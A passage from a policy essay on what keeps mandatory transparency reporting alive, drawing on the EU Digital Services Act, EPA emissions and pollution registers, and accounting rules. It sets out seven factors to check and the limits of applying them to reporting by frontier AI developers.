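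The Digital Services Act makes it harder for companies to stop reporting in Europe. Most online services must report on content moderation once a year, and those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must do so every six months. The largest services also need a yearly independent audit and must let qualified researchers study public data. The first reports were difficult to compare, so the European Commission wrote a common template, which companies had to use for data from July 2025 onwards. A company that breaks the law can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

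The Commission used this power in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to data. American officials denounced the fine as an attack on American companies, so the platforms are now joined in opposing the European rules by the US government, which can threaten trade measures but cannot amend the Act.

### Seven things to check

These programmes suggest seven factors that anyone can check before a series runs into trouble.

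| Factor | What to check | Evidence from older programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Does a statute require the report, or only a promise or an agency's rule? | X let its worldwide report lapse but published the one EU law required |
| Fixed interval | Is there a date, and who can move it? | EPA moved the deadline for 2025 emissions twice |
| Independent publisher | Can the organisation that would look bad hold the report back? | Facebook withheld an edition of its own report on popular posts |
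| Secure budget | Will there be staff and working systems when the report is due? | EPA's reporting software was not ready |
| Organised users | Who would notice a cut, and could they do anything about it? | Environmental groups defended the pollution register, while few union members read union accounts |
| Stable measures | Can readers compare this report with the last one? | Factories kept reporting in pounds, while X changed its rules between reports |
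| Who may amend | Who can weaken the report, and who can restore it? | EPA weakened the pollution register by itself, and Congress restored it |

The list leaves out companies that benefit from disclosure, because outsiders can rarely tell in advance which ones will. When such companies appear, as they did in the dispute over greenhouse gases, they count as organised users.

Three programmes and a handful of older cases are too few to show how much each factor matters. A legal basis seems to matter most for whether reports appear at all, and organised users for whether the reports stay useful. Union accounts had a legal basis but no organised users. No law required Meta to keep CrowdTangle running, and the company closed it over the objections of its devoted users.

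The factors can also conflict. A rule that is hard to amend resists political attacks, but it can lock in a measure that no longer works. Fung, Graham and colleagues (2007), in *Transparency Policies*, warn of a "tyranny of outdated benchmarks" and recommend regular, well-funded reviews. But a review gives whoever runs it a chance to weaken the report, so it matters whether that is the company, an agency or a legislature.

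### Where the comparison with AI fails

Emissions have agreed units. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, so the EPA can add up thousands of reports and compare the total with the year before. Nobody can add up the risks from two AI models, and testers keep replacing the tests.

The register lasted, and people found uses for it, even though its agreed unit did not measure danger. Factories report pounds of chemicals, and a pound of one can do far more harm than a pound of another. AI developers could similarly report simple counts, such as how many models they use internally, how many hours a safeguard was switched off and how many days they took to report an incident. These figures would show whether a company's practices were improving, but not how close a model had come to causing a catastrophe.

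Good measures can also come after the reporting starts. In 1934 Congress gave regulators the power to set uniform accounting standards, but American companies did not have to say which accounting methods they used until 1963. Investors managed with reports that were hard to compare, and each financial scandal brought some improvement. There may not be 40 years to improve AI reporting this way, and a scandal that prompted improvements could do much more harm than a stock market crash.

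If one of 8,200 emitters refuses to report, the national total hardly changes. There are also only a few frontier developers, so a large share of the evidence is lost if one stops reporting. But a regulator expecting so few reports can easily notice that one is missing.

The biggest difference is what readers can do with the information. A shopper can buy healthier food, and a community group could oppose a bank's merger. Fung and colleagues argue that disclosure suits a problem only if it is acceptable for some people to end up better protected than others. They give leaded petrol as a counterexample. Congress could have required labels and let drivers choose, but lead can seriously damage children's nervous systems. Legislators banned it because they would not accept some communities breathing more of it than others. A catastrophe caused by an AI model would also harm people who never chose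 to use it, so customers who read the reports and switched to a safer company could not protect everyone else. Governments themselves would have to act on the reports.
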